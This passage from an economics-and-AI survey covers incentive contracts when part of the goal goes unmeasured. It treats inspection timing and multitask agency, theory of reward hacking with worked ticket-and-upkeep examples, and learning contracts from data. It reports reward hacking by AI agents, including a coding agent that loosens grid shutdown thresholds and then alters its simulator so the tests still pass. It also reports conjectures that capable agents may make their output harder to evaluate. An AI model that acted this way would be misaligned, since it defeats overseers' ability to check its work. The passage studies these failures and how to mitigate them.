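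More general models differ on when surprise is useful. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a regulator who inspects a firm with a reputation for quality. The regulator should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, if the main purpose is to give the firm an incentive, and hold periodic reviews if he mainly wants information. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023), the principal fires an agent he catches shirking. Periodic inspections are best if work mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random ones are best if it mainly delays a breakdown, which is closer to upkeep. But in *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), where the agent can report its own lapses, inspections at fixed times produce the most compliance.

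### Paying or stopping halfway

Inspecting the code helps the owner because sound code proves that the maintainer did mixed work. Zhang and Fang (2026), in *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, ask more generally what a principal gains from seeing an intermediate state. In their model, the agent takes one hidden action that leads to this state, then another that leads to the final outcome. The principal values only the outcome, but he can pay the agent or end the project based on the intermediate state.

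In their example of an early payment, a student writes a program that is worth 5 to a teacher if it works. Preparing properly costs the student 1.8 and gives a 90% chance of passing a midterm presentation. An unprepared student always fails it. A student who passes always produces a working program. One who fails has a 10% chance of producing one without further effort, or an 80% chance with effort that costs 2. If the teacher can pay only for a working program, the best payment is 20/9, which leaves her an average profit of 2.53. Paying 2 for passing the presentation and 0.1 for a working program raises her average profit to 2.66, and dropping the 0.1 would raise it to 2.75. The early payment is cheaper because an unprepared student can never collect it, but could still produce a working program by luck and collect a payment for that.

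In their example of early termination, an employer gains 10 if a task succeeds. Initial effort costs the worker 8 and almost guarantees a good interim evaluation, after which success is certain. After a bad evaluation, the worker can still succeed with probability 0.6 at a cost of 4. The employer earns at most 1.2 by paying for success alone. If he promises 8.2 for success but stops the project after a bad evaluation, the worker makes the initial effort and the employer earns about 1.8. The employer must commit to this threat in advance, because after a bad evaluation he would earn 1.08 by letting the worker continue.

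Whether the intermediate state helps depends on what it reveals. Zhang and Fang prove that neither early payments nor termination adds anything if each outcome can follow only one intermediate state, because the outcome already reveals that state. If the agent has no choice at the first stage and chance determines the state, early payments add nothing, but the principal can still benefit from terminating unpromising projects. If the state reveals the first action, both methods can help, and the gain can grow in proportion to the number of first actions times the number of second actions.

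A code audit is a good basis for the maintainer's bonus if wear in the code reflects her choices, but a poor one if it mostly reflects changes in other people's software. The model has only two stages, and the principal benefits only at the end, whereas an owner who collects revenue every week would lose some of it by stopping the work.

### Scores that reward accumulated effort

Teachers and other evaluators who cannot pay a bonus may still be able to motivate an agent who values later rewards. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's one-shot model, no monotone grading rule could make a student study if an hour of study added 1 to each mark while an hour of cheating added 3 to one of them. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) extends the model to several rounds with the same student. Knowledge carries over to later rounds, whereas a copied answer helps only once. The teacher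 announces the rules for all rounds in advance, and the student maximises her total score across rounds.

If the test and the homework each count for half, an hour of cheating earns 1.5 in the current round only. An hour of study earns 1 in the current round and 1 in each later round, so the student studies whenever at least one more round follows. She cheats in the last round, and no monotone rule can stop her, because the last round is the same as the one-shot problem.

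If she forgets most of what she learns, the course has to be longer. If each later round benefits from only a tenth of the original study, an hour of study earns 1 plus 0.1 for every remaining round, and five more rounds are needed to match cheating.

Harris and colleagues prove that if any monotone scoring rules can induce a sequence of efforts over several rounds, some sequence of linear rules can too. When marks rise in proportion to effort, an evaluator can also find nearly optimal rules in polynomial time. They also give a formula for how many extra rounds are enough to induce a single kind of effort. As printed, the formula gives zero for the classroom example, where one round is not enough. Its maximum and minimum appear to be swapped. Correcting this gives two extra rounds, which are enough, although one extra round is enough with equal weights.

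The student in this model does not discount later scores. With a discount factor γ, full retention and an endless course, an hour of study would earn 1/(1 − γ), so she would study only if γ were at least 1/3. The teacher also has to know how effective each activity is and how well its effects last. Unwanted effort can also accumulate, for example if a student builds up a file of old exam answers. The formula applies only if study adds more to later marks than cheating does.

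### Tests that get harder in small steps

Skill usually fades without practice. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) includes this decay in an MDP whose state is a person's current level and true skill. At each level, the person takes a test and moves up, moves down or stays, and higher levels bring larger rewards. The person can raise both skill and the test score through improvement, or raise only the score through gaming, which costs less per unit.

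Improvement can still cost less than gaming over time, because part of it lasts. In the main simulation, people keep 90% of their skill from one period to the next, and a unit of effort costs 0.80 for improvement and 0.75 for gaming. Someone with enough skill to score 3 can maintain it by replacing 0.3 each period, at a cost of 0.24, while someone with no skill has to fake the full 3 every period, at a cost of 2.25.

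It is hard to get people to build the skill in the first place. Huang and colleagues propose a series of tests that starts within reach of a complete beginner and rises in steps small enough that, even after some skill has faded, the next test is still worth working for. In their model, a person who never games the tests spends most of the time near the top level. Someone who never improves eventually loses any initial skill and stays around the highest level worth attempting without it. If the steps are small enough, the honest person also has the higher average payoff. This condition fails if gaming takes far less effort than improvement or if each promotion brings too large a reward.

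These theorems compare two people with fixed habits who look only one period ahead. Such a person, if free to choose, would always game, because gaming takes less effort now. Huang and colleagues have no proof for people who plan further ahead, but they used reinforcement learning to approximate the best long-run plan. That plan could involve more improvement than gaming, especially when the steps were small. In another simulation, people who improved occasionally, but less than a tenth of the time, made the tests less accurate than people who never improved, because a little real skill helped them reach more levels at which to cheat.

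### When the principal sees only noisy results

The sound-or-worn example is unrealistic in that an owner who knew the numbers could work out what the maintainer had done from the ticket count alone, since 10, 6, 4 and 0 tickets each arise in only one way. *Myopic Agency* (Zhu, 2013) studies a similar choice with noisy results. The principal sees only whether output is high or low. The long-term action produces high output with probability p. The short-term action guarantees high output today but risks a bad state tomorrow, in which output is certain to be low. Compared with the long-term action, it raises expected output by 1 − p today and lowers it by Q tomorrow. Zhu assumes that γQ > 1 − p, which has the same form as 6γ > 4 and makes the short-term action wasteful.

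The agent also gets a private benefit, g, from the short-term action. Let Δ be today's incentive, meaning how much more the agent can expect in present and future pay after high output than after low output. The short-term action brings the agent an extra (1 − p)Δ + g today. If Δ′ is tomorrow's incentive after high output today, the action also costs the agent γQΔ′. The principal therefore needs

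Δ′ ≥ [(1 − p)Δ + g] / (γQ).

A stronger reward today makes the short-term action more tempting, so it requires a stronger reward tomorrow. The cheapest contract starts with no incentive, raises it after each high output and returns it to zero after a low one. With p = Q = 0.8, γ = 0.9 and g = 0.36, the incentive over a run of successes rises from 0 to 0.50, 0.64 and 0.68, approaching 0.69. A constant incentive would have to be 0.69 from the start. The contract rewards unbroken runs of good results because a shortcut tends to break them. It could not protect upkeep if neglecting it never affected output.

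Zhu interprets managing the firm today and managing it tomorrow as two tasks in Holmström and Milgrom's sense. Other economists have since built dynamic models with several tasks. In Szydlowski's *Incentives, project choice, and dynamic multitasking* (2019), a manager can work or shirk on several projects whose outputs the firm observes separately. After bad results, the firm may punish the manager with extra work on a project that loses money, because this costs the firm less than firing the manager. Hoffmann and Pfeil's *Dynamic multitasking and managerial investment incentives* (2021) considers a manager whose investment in future profits lowers current results. The best contract produces too much investment in firms where investment returns are high and too little where they are low. Gryglewicz, Mayer and Morellec (2019) likewise find that the best contract can push either short-term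 or long-term investment above the efficient level. In Hackbarth, Rivera and Wong's *Optimal Short-Termism* (2021), shareholders may even want some neglect of the future, because they keep all the gains from a manager's short-term effort but share the gains from long-term effort with the firm's lenders.

### Rewarding the search for new approaches

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Nicholas Wu, 2026) presents another dynamic version of Holmström and Milgrom's problem. It was the first as far as Wu knew, but the papers above came earlier, and Szydlowski cites two still older ones, from 2007 and 2011. The choice of tasks is the newer part of Wu's model. An entrepreneur divides effort between pursuing existing approaches to a problem and trying new ones. Each new approach costs c and has a probability ν of being workable. An investor cannot see how the effort is divided, but does see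 any breakthrough and gives the entrepreneur a share of its value.

The entrepreneur bears the whole cost of each new approach but receives only part of the benefit, so with a fixed share they try too few. If the investor can commit to a changing share and both know how hard the problem is, the share should fall over time towards c/ν, which is about 0.59 in Wu's numerical example (c = 0.5, ν = 0.85). A new approach raises the chance of success now and in every later period, so the investor wants exploration early, and a falling share gives the entrepreneur a reason not to delay. If the investor cannot commit, they offer the same share throughout.

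The agent's choices have lasting effects in both Zhu's and Wu's models, but incentives rise after success in Zhu's and fall as time passes without success in Wu's. One reason is that success ends the project for Wu's entrepreneur, whereas Zhu's agent has to keep succeeding. In Wu's model, uncertainty about the problem's difficulty can also make incentives rise for a while, because both sides become more pessimistic as failures accumulate and the investor may have to offer more to keep the search going. If even a hard problem is solvable, the share eventually approaches c/ν again.

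These results apply only to contracts under which the entrepreneur's best response changes smoothly, so they do not cover contracts with deadlines. The investor values only the breakthrough and observes it, so the true objective is fully measured, although the division of effort is hidden.

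## Theory: optimising a reward that omits part of the goal

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Suppose the owner replaces the maintainer with an AI coding agent and trains it on a reward for each closed ticket. The agent needs no salary and doesn't get tired, but its reward still omits upkeep. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such a reward to an incomplete contract, which leaves some situations uncovered. Economists and legal scholars regard nearly all contracts as incomplete, because drafters cannot foresee everything and leave out terms that a court could not verify. Similarly, reward designers overlook side effects and leave out goals that no known method can turn into a reward. Drafters and designers may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to revise the terms later.

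The comparison lets designers borrow results from economics. Holmström and Milgrom's work implies that a designer who has only an unreliable reward for considerate driving may need to weaken a self-driving car's reward for speed. A designer can also tie the reward to the wider results of the work, much as an economist would sell the firm to the agent. For example, a program that labels photos on a social network could receive a lower reward when its labels cause bad publicity.

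The comparison between a human agent and an AI system is imperfect. A human agent already has her own interests and bargains over her pay, whereas the designer sets an AI system's goal. In principle the designer and the system have no conflict, but one arises once the designer trains the system on a reward that differs from what he wants.

Human contracts also contain implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because its reward covers only the boxes. A human mover with the same contract walks around the vase, since she expects to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will have to learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and to count that against those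 actions. Today's language models can often make such predictions, but rewarding them for closed tickets gives them no reason to act on what they predict.

### When further optimisation does harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when the principal's loss from an incomplete reward has no limit. In their model, the principal cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A resource constraint means that more of one attribute eventually requires less of another. The robot's reward rises with some attributes and does not depend on the rest, and the robot keeps changing the world until the reward is as high as it can get.

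If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute.

An invented example shows how much utility an owner can lose when the reward omits part of the goal. Let x be the quality of ticket service and y the condition of the code, both scaled to equal zero at the best balance. The owner's true utility is x + y, the constraint is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, and the reward is x alone.

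| Ticket service (x, rewarded) | Condition of the code (y, omitted) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.05 | −0.55 |
| 0.690 | −5 | −4.31 |
| 0.693 | −10 | −9.31 |

The true utility rises with the reward at first, because the company has been neglecting its tickets, but falls after the second row. Between the last two rows, the agent gives up 5 units of upkeep for about 0.003 units of ticket service, and the reward does not penalise the lost upkeep.

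The general theorem has two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, continued optimisation pushes true utility below any given level, whichever attributes the reward includes. If the first condition fails, some incomplete reward and some path of optimisation avoid this result. For example, under the constraint x + y ≤ 0, the agent could trade upkeep for tickets one for one forever, and the owner's utility could stay at zero.

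The second condition limits the theorem more than its wording suggests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If the reward covers only the first two, the system ends with 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1 out of a possible 20. The loss is limited because a negative attribute uses up resources under this constraint just as a positive one does, so the system gains nothing by pushing an attribute below zero. The example breaks their assumption that the constraint tightens as any attribute rises, although they present it as meeting their conditions.

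### Updating the reward

The principal can avoid these losses by changing the reward as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the first row of the table, the sensitivity is 2.72 for tickets and 0.61 for upkeep, so the owner should reward tickets alone. In the second row, both are 1, so the owner should stop.

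With more attributes, the principal rewards the most sensitive ones, lets the robot take a small step, then chooses again. Each step improves true utility if the robot wastes nothing. If the robot might be wasteful, the only safe response is to switch it off at once, because it could wreck the code for a tiny gain in tickets.

Another remedy is to have the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any increase in a suitable reward then also increases true utility. The principal can combine the two remedies by rewarding the most and least sensitive attributes at each step while the robot holds the others fixed. This eventually leads to the best possible state.

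For this to work, the principal has to see the omitted attributes and know how much each one currently matters, even though he could not write them all into the reward. An owner with only a ticket count would not notice when he had reached the second row. The principal also has to react faster than the agent changes things, and the agent must not interfere with his updates.

### Which surrogates are safe to optimise

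In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether a Markov decision process can have a surrogate reward that is incomplete but never misleads the principal. They call a surrogate and a true reward *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the surrogate but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, switching to a policy that scores higher on the surrogate never lowers the true reward.

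In their example, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A surrogate that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room. A surrogate that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

The first surrogate is safe only if the robot never acts at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the surrogate and 1 on the true reward. One that randomly cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the first behaviour to the second raises the surrogate but lowers the true reward, so the pair is hackable when random behaviour is allowed.

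Skalse and colleagues prove that the same problem arises in every MDP. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable surrogate must either rank all policies as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The proof is simplest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start to choose between two plans. If the surrogate is unhackable and not constant, one plan is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Varying the odds of the coin toss between these two plans produces every value in between.

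Any other policy has the same true reward as a coin toss that picks the best plan with some probability α, and the same surrogate reward as a coin toss that picks it with some probability β. If α and β differ, a coin toss with a probability between them is better than the policy on one reward and worse on the other, so the pair is hackable. For an unhackable pair, α must therefore equal β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

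The theorem still applies if the designer considers only policies that score almost perfectly on the surrogate, but not if the designer considers only a finite list of policies. For any true reward and any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, some surrogate is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. A designer could in principle approve a list of plans and optimise only among those.

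Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since it counts a pair of policies even if training would never find them. A dishwashing agent is unlikely to discover a low-scoring policy that solves climate change, but the existence of such a policy would make the reward hackable. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against hacking but does not show how often hacking happens. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a narrower test, which compares only the best policy under the repaired reward with a reference policy, and gives a no-hacking result for that pair.

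### Stopping early

Since the principal cannot obtain a perfect surrogate, it might limit how far the agent optimises an imperfect one. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show when to stop optimising. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They represent each policy by its *occupancy measure*, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's total reward is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so each reward function defines a fixed direction in the space of occupancy measures. The angle between two directions measures how far the rewards disagree, much as in Baker's model of distorted measures.

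A two-dimensional example shows why true reward first rises and then falls. The coding agent divides its time between tickets, upkeep and idling. The surrogate gives a reward of 1 for tickets and 0 for upkeep, while the true reward is 1 for tickets and 1.5 for upkeep, so their directions are 56° apart. Training starts with 20% of the time on tickets, 20% on upkeep and the rest idle, and always moves in the direction that raises the surrogate fastest. Ticket work first replaces idle time until the split is 80% tickets and 20% upkeep, which raises the true reward from 0.5 to 1.1. After that, more ticket work has to replace upkeep, and the true reward falls to 1.0 at 100% tickets.

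The stopping rule uses the surrogate's gain per unit of distance moved. A step at an angle φ to the surrogate's direction gains cos φ per unit, if the surrogate's direction has length 1. If the true reward may lie up to θ away from the surrogate, it may lie up to φ + θ away from the step, and it falls if that angle exceeds 90°. This is possible exactly when

cos φ < sin θ.

The principal should therefore stop as soon as the gain per unit drops below sin θ. Here the gain is 1 on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second, and sin 56° is 0.83, so training stops at the corner. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point gives the best worst-case result along the path if each step gains less than the one before.

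The rule prevents the fall but does not find the best behaviour, which in this example is to spend all the time on upkeep, for a true reward of 1.5. It can also stop too soon. If the surrogate had been correct, stopping at the corner would have left the owner with 0.2 less reward.

Karwowski and colleagues measured this loss in small artificial MDPs with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Early stopping prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The principal also needs an upper limit for the angle θ, and he loses the guarantee if he sets it too low. He can estimate the angle by having experts judge the true reward in a sample of cases, but this again requires some way of assessing what the surrogate omits.

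### Staying close to known behaviour

The principal can also limit how far the agent's behaviour moves from a known base policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) treat a surrogate as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. For example, in ordinary traffic a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable surrogate for a program that controls some of the cars. Unlike an unhackable surrogate, a reasonable surrogate may be badly wrong in situations that rarely occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the surrogate produces a lower true reward than the base policy did.

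Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an agent can safely gain true reward by maximising the surrogate minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. A short argument gives a guarantee of this kind. Suppose we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The surrogate then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error. Under the base policy, this error has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward.

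A new policy can seek out situations where the error is high. How much it gains that way depends on how far its occupancy measure ν departs from the base policy's occupancy measure μ, here scaled so that each adds up to 1. The chi-squared divergence measures this departure:

χ² = Σ (ν − μ)² / μ,

where the sum runs over all states and actions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new policy is at most √χ². Therefore

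true gain ≥ [surrogate gain − √(1 − r²) √χ²] / r.

The true reward is sure to rise if the surrogate gain exceeds 0.6√χ² at a correlation of 0.8, or 0.87√χ² at a correlation of 0.5.

This penalty is well suited to the earlier problem of actions that rarely appear in past records. Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time splitting tickets into several entries. Raising this to 21% adds 4 to χ², while raising ordinary ticket work from 50% to 70% adds only 0.08. If the base policy never splits entries, any splitting makes χ² infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

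Developers who train language models on human feedback already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing occupancy measures instead, because these also capture which states the actions lead to. This gave a higher true reward in every environment they tested, including simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends this by training the agent against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. This improved worst-case results in five environments.

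These guarantees compare the agent with the base policy, which may itself be poor. They also depend on r, and a correlation with upkeep can't be calculated from records that don't include it.

### How much a reward has to specify

The designer could try to avoid these limits by describing the goal in more detail. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much detail would be enough for a very capable agent. They consider rewards that depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it. In one example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and earns rewards for avoiding outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

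They define a catastrophe as a result worse than some threshold V, which lies between two baselines. A robot that acts without any knowledge of the world probably falls over and does little harm. A highly capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world in ways that destroy most of what people value.

Let ε be the average value of optimising an arbitrary reward plus half a standard deviation. Let p be the largest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. Marklund and colleagues prove that a surrogate which avoids catastrophe must carry at least

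(1/p) × [ V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε)) ]

bits of information about the true reward. The part in brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to reach a particular safe outcome, so the reward has to identify many alternatives.

The bound can be very large or manageable. If V = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the bound is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a lot of human feedback but a small file. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured how much information an outcome takes or how many outcomes the reward must cover.

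The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one tells you nothing about another. Human preferences are more regular. Someone who learns that a blackout in one city is bad can infer that a blackout in the next city is bad too. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, but the groups' values must still be independent of one another. Both theorems also require the true reward to be independent of what the agent can bring about. The results describe a serious risk under these assumptions, but it is much less certain that they apply to real systems.

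Marklund and colleagues have a more hopeful result for less powerful optimisation. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then optimising some surrogate to some limited degree does better than the harmless baseline, however few bits the designer can supply. The theorem does not identify the right surrogate or limit. They recommend early stopping, staying near a base policy, and research on systems that keep learning people's preferences while in use.

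### The multitask model applied to AI

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang return to the model of Holmström and Milgrom and apply it to AI. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality. Effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns, and each unit of that quality is worth wᵢ to the principal. The evaluation covers some dimensions, with reward weights rᵢ, and omits the others. The agent acts partly on the evaluation and partly on the true objective, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the evaluation. It therefore behaves as if the weights were

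λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension, and

(1 − λ)wᵢ for an omitted one.

Wang and Huang divide each of these by the true weight wᵢ to get a *distortion index* Dᵢ. The index equals 1 − λ for every omitted dimension and is higher for every measured one.

Their first proposition is that omitted dimensions get less effort than they should. At the ideal division of effort, an extra unit adds the same true value in every dimension, so wᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ) equals a constant m for all i. At the agent's division, Dᵢwᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ) equals another constant m*. Both conditions assume that every dimension gets some effort.

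Suppose an omitted dimension got at least its ideal effort. Because of diminishing returns, its marginal product would be no higher than at the ideal, which requires m* ≤ (1 − λ)m. Every measured dimension has an index above 1 − λ, so its marginal product would be strictly lower than at the ideal and its effort strictly higher. The other omitted dimensions would also get at least their ideal effort. Total effort would then exceed the budget, so the agent must put less than the ideal effort into every omitted dimension.

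That proof is sound, but Wang and Huang draw other conclusions from the index that do not follow. They propose calculating the index before deployment to predict where an agent will spend too much or too little effort. The example below tests this with λ = 0.5 and quality equal to the square root of effort in each dimension, so effort is proportional to the square of the agent's weight.

| Dimension | True weight | Reward weight | Index | Ideal effort | Agent's effort |
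|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 67% | 58% |
| Speed of reply | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 17% | 40% |
| Upkeep | 1 | None | 0.5 | 17% | 2% |

According to their corollary, a dimension with a higher index gets more effort when all dimensions have the same production function. Here, speed of reply has the highest index, but tickets get more effort. The agent responds to the index times the true weight, so the index ranks effort reliably only if the true weights are equal.

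The corollary also implies, incorrectly, that an index above 1 indicates too much effort. Tickets have an index of 1.5 and a reward weight twice their true weight, yet they get less than their ideal share because the budget is fixed and the even stronger reward for speed draws effort away from them. The correct threshold is m*/m, which is about 1.6 here and depends on all the dimensions. A designer therefore has to solve the whole allocation problem to predict overinvestment.

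In Wang and Huang's model, the principal's true objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, so a single grade equal to that sum would give the agent exactly the right incentives. This undermines their argument against developers who hope that one overall grade could cover everything in an agent's work. Wang and Huang argue that a single number loses the most information because it carries only one dimension of feedback, but the harm comes from omitting qualities or weighting them wrongly, however many numbers the evaluation produces. A grade equal to the weighted sum would still be hard to construct, because the grader would have to measure upkeep.

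In the model, if the designer makes all the reward weights very small, the agent's weights become nearly proportional to the true ones, and it divides its effort almost ideally. This remedy corresponds to the fixed wage in Holmström and Milgrom. It works because the model assumes that the agent's total effort is fixed and that the agent already cares somewhat about the true objective. A developer who relies on the reward to teach the agent its task cannot count on either assumption.

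### More tools and more capable agents

Wang and Huang's second proposition concerns agents that use many tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so do a certain fraction of the pairs of tools, because an agent can misuse one tool's output in another. If a fifth of all pairs matter, 10 tools bring at least 19 dimensions and 100 tools at least 1,090. A developer who can evaluate two dimensions per tool could cover all 19 dimensions with 10 tools, but at most 18% of the dimensions with 100. As the number of tools grows, the covered fraction approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

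This follows from the assumptions if each dimension needs its own evaluation. Wang and Huang also conclude that the distortion grows without limit, but the proposition they cite, their first, shows only that some distortion exists. If most of the new dimensions matter little, or if one test covers many of them, the principal's loss may stay small while the uncovered fraction grows.

So far, the agent has taken its evaluation as given. Wang and Huang also make two conjectures about agents that can weaken the evaluation. The first is that an agent below some level of capability puts all its effort into the work, while one above it spends part of its effort on making its output harder to assess. The second is that, just above this level, a more capable agent may leave the principal worse off. Their argument for the first is partial because they do not prove that the net benefit of weakening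 the evaluation keeps rising with capability. The second depends on the first, and also requires the change in behaviour to be sharp enough to outweigh the extra work a more capable agent can do.

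## Statistical guarantees: learning a contract from data

The contracts described so far require the owner to know what each task is worth to him. Often he doesn't, but he has records of what he paid, what he measured and how the business did. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) studies how he can learn the best contract for several tasks from such records.

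### Paying a fixed fraction of each task's worth

In Zuo's model, every task has a noisy measure that is right on average. Each round, the principal also sees his total benefit, such as the week's revenue, which is noisy too. The average benefit is θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + …, where aᵢ is the agent's effort on task i and θᵢ is the unknown worth of a unit of that effort. The principal pays the agent a rate βᵢ per unit of each measure and no fixed wage. The agent is risk-neutral.

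The cost of effort, c(a), is *homogeneous of degree k*, which means that doubling every effort multiplies the cost by 2ᵏ. A quadratic cost has k = 2.

The agent raises each effort until its marginal cost equals its rate, so βᵢ = cᵢ, where cᵢ is the derivative of c with respect to aᵢ. Her expected pay is then the sum of aᵢcᵢ over all tasks. By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, this sum equals k·c(a). The principal therefore keeps

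θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … − k·c(a),

which is highest when θᵢ = k·cᵢ for every task. Since cᵢ = βᵢ, the best rates are

βᵢ = θᵢ / k.

With quadratic costs, Zuo's principal pays half of what each task is worth. Holmström and Milgrom's owner would pay a risk-neutral maintainer the full worth and recover the money by lowering the fixed wage, but Zuo's model has no fixed wage.

The best rates do not depend on which tasks an agent finds hard, so the principal can offer everyone the same contract and pool the data, provided that all agents share the same k and he knows it. Homogeneity also implies that the agent's effort cost is lowest when she does nothing. The model therefore has no maintainer who does some upkeep unpaid, and no voluntary upkeep for a ticket bonus to displace.

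### Why ordinary regression underpays badly measured tasks

The obvious way to estimate θ is to regress the benefit on the measures. This fails because the measures contain noise. A week with a high upkeep score is partly a week of good work and partly a week in which the reviewer was generous, and generosity brings in no revenue. Benefit therefore rises less steeply with the score than with the effort behind it. For a single task, the estimate approaches

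θ × (variance of effort) / (variance of effort + variance of noise).

Suppose the task is worth 1, effort a costs the maintainer ½a², and the noise varies as much as the effort does. The regression then gives a value of 0.5 for the task, however many weeks of data the owner has, so he sets a rate of 0.25 instead of 0.5. At a rate β, the maintainer's effort is β and the owner keeps β − β². The owner's payoff is therefore 0.1875 instead of 0.25, a loss of a quarter.

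With two tasks, the error also changes their estimated values relative to each other. Suppose tickets and upkeep are each worth 1, the ticket count is exact, and the upkeep score is as noisy as in the last example. If past efforts on the two tasks were uncorrelated, the regression estimates are 1 for tickets and 0.5 for upkeep. If maintainers who did more of one also tended to do more of the other, with a correlation of 0.5, the estimates are 1.29 for tickets and 0.43 for upkeep, because the ticket count then carries information about upkeep that the noisy score lacks.

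In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the owner also pays a lower rate on a noisy measure, but he does so to limit the risk to a risk-averse maintainer. The maintainer here is risk-neutral, so the low rate is a mistake.

### Using the contract as an experiment

To fix this, Zuo looks at how the measures and the benefit respond when the contract changes. The owner chooses the rate himself, so it is unrelated to the luck in that week's score. Economists call a variable used this way an *instrumental variable*.

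Suppose he pays 0.2 per unit in some weeks and 0.6 in others, choosing at random. With a cost of ½a², effort averages 0.2 and 0.6. The noise averages out, so the measured effort rises by 0.4 between the two groups of weeks and so does the benefit. Their ratio is 1, which is the correct worth. With several tasks, Zuo uses the condition that, for each rate βᵢ, the average of

βᵢ × (benefit − θ₁x₁ − θ₂x₂ − …)

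is zero at the true θ, where the x's are the measures. This gives one equation per task. To solve them, the owner has to vary the rates independently. If he always pays the same two rates, he learns what the resulting mix of work is worth but not what each part contributes.

The principal also has to avoid setting rates in response to events that affect the benefit. For example, an owner who raises the pay for upkeep whenever customers start leaving will see high rates alongside falling revenue, and may conclude that upkeep is worth little.

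Varying the rates can help even when upkeep has no measure, although this goes beyond Zuo's model. In Holmström and Milgrom's substitutes case, where both tasks are worth 1, each extra unit of ticket effort displaces half a unit of upkeep. If the owner's benefit figure includes the value of upkeep, it rises by only 0.5 for each extra unit of ticket effort. By varying the rates, he can then learn the net value of ticket effort, which is the numerator in their formula for the best ticket rate. If the benefit figure leaves upkeep out, he gets 1 instead of 0.5.

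### What the learning costs

An owner who starts without records has to pay for experiments. With d tasks and T rounds in total, Zuo's *explore-then-commit* algorithm first pays for one task at a time, at a rate of 1, for √T rounds each. It then estimates θ and offers the rates θ/k for the remaining rounds.

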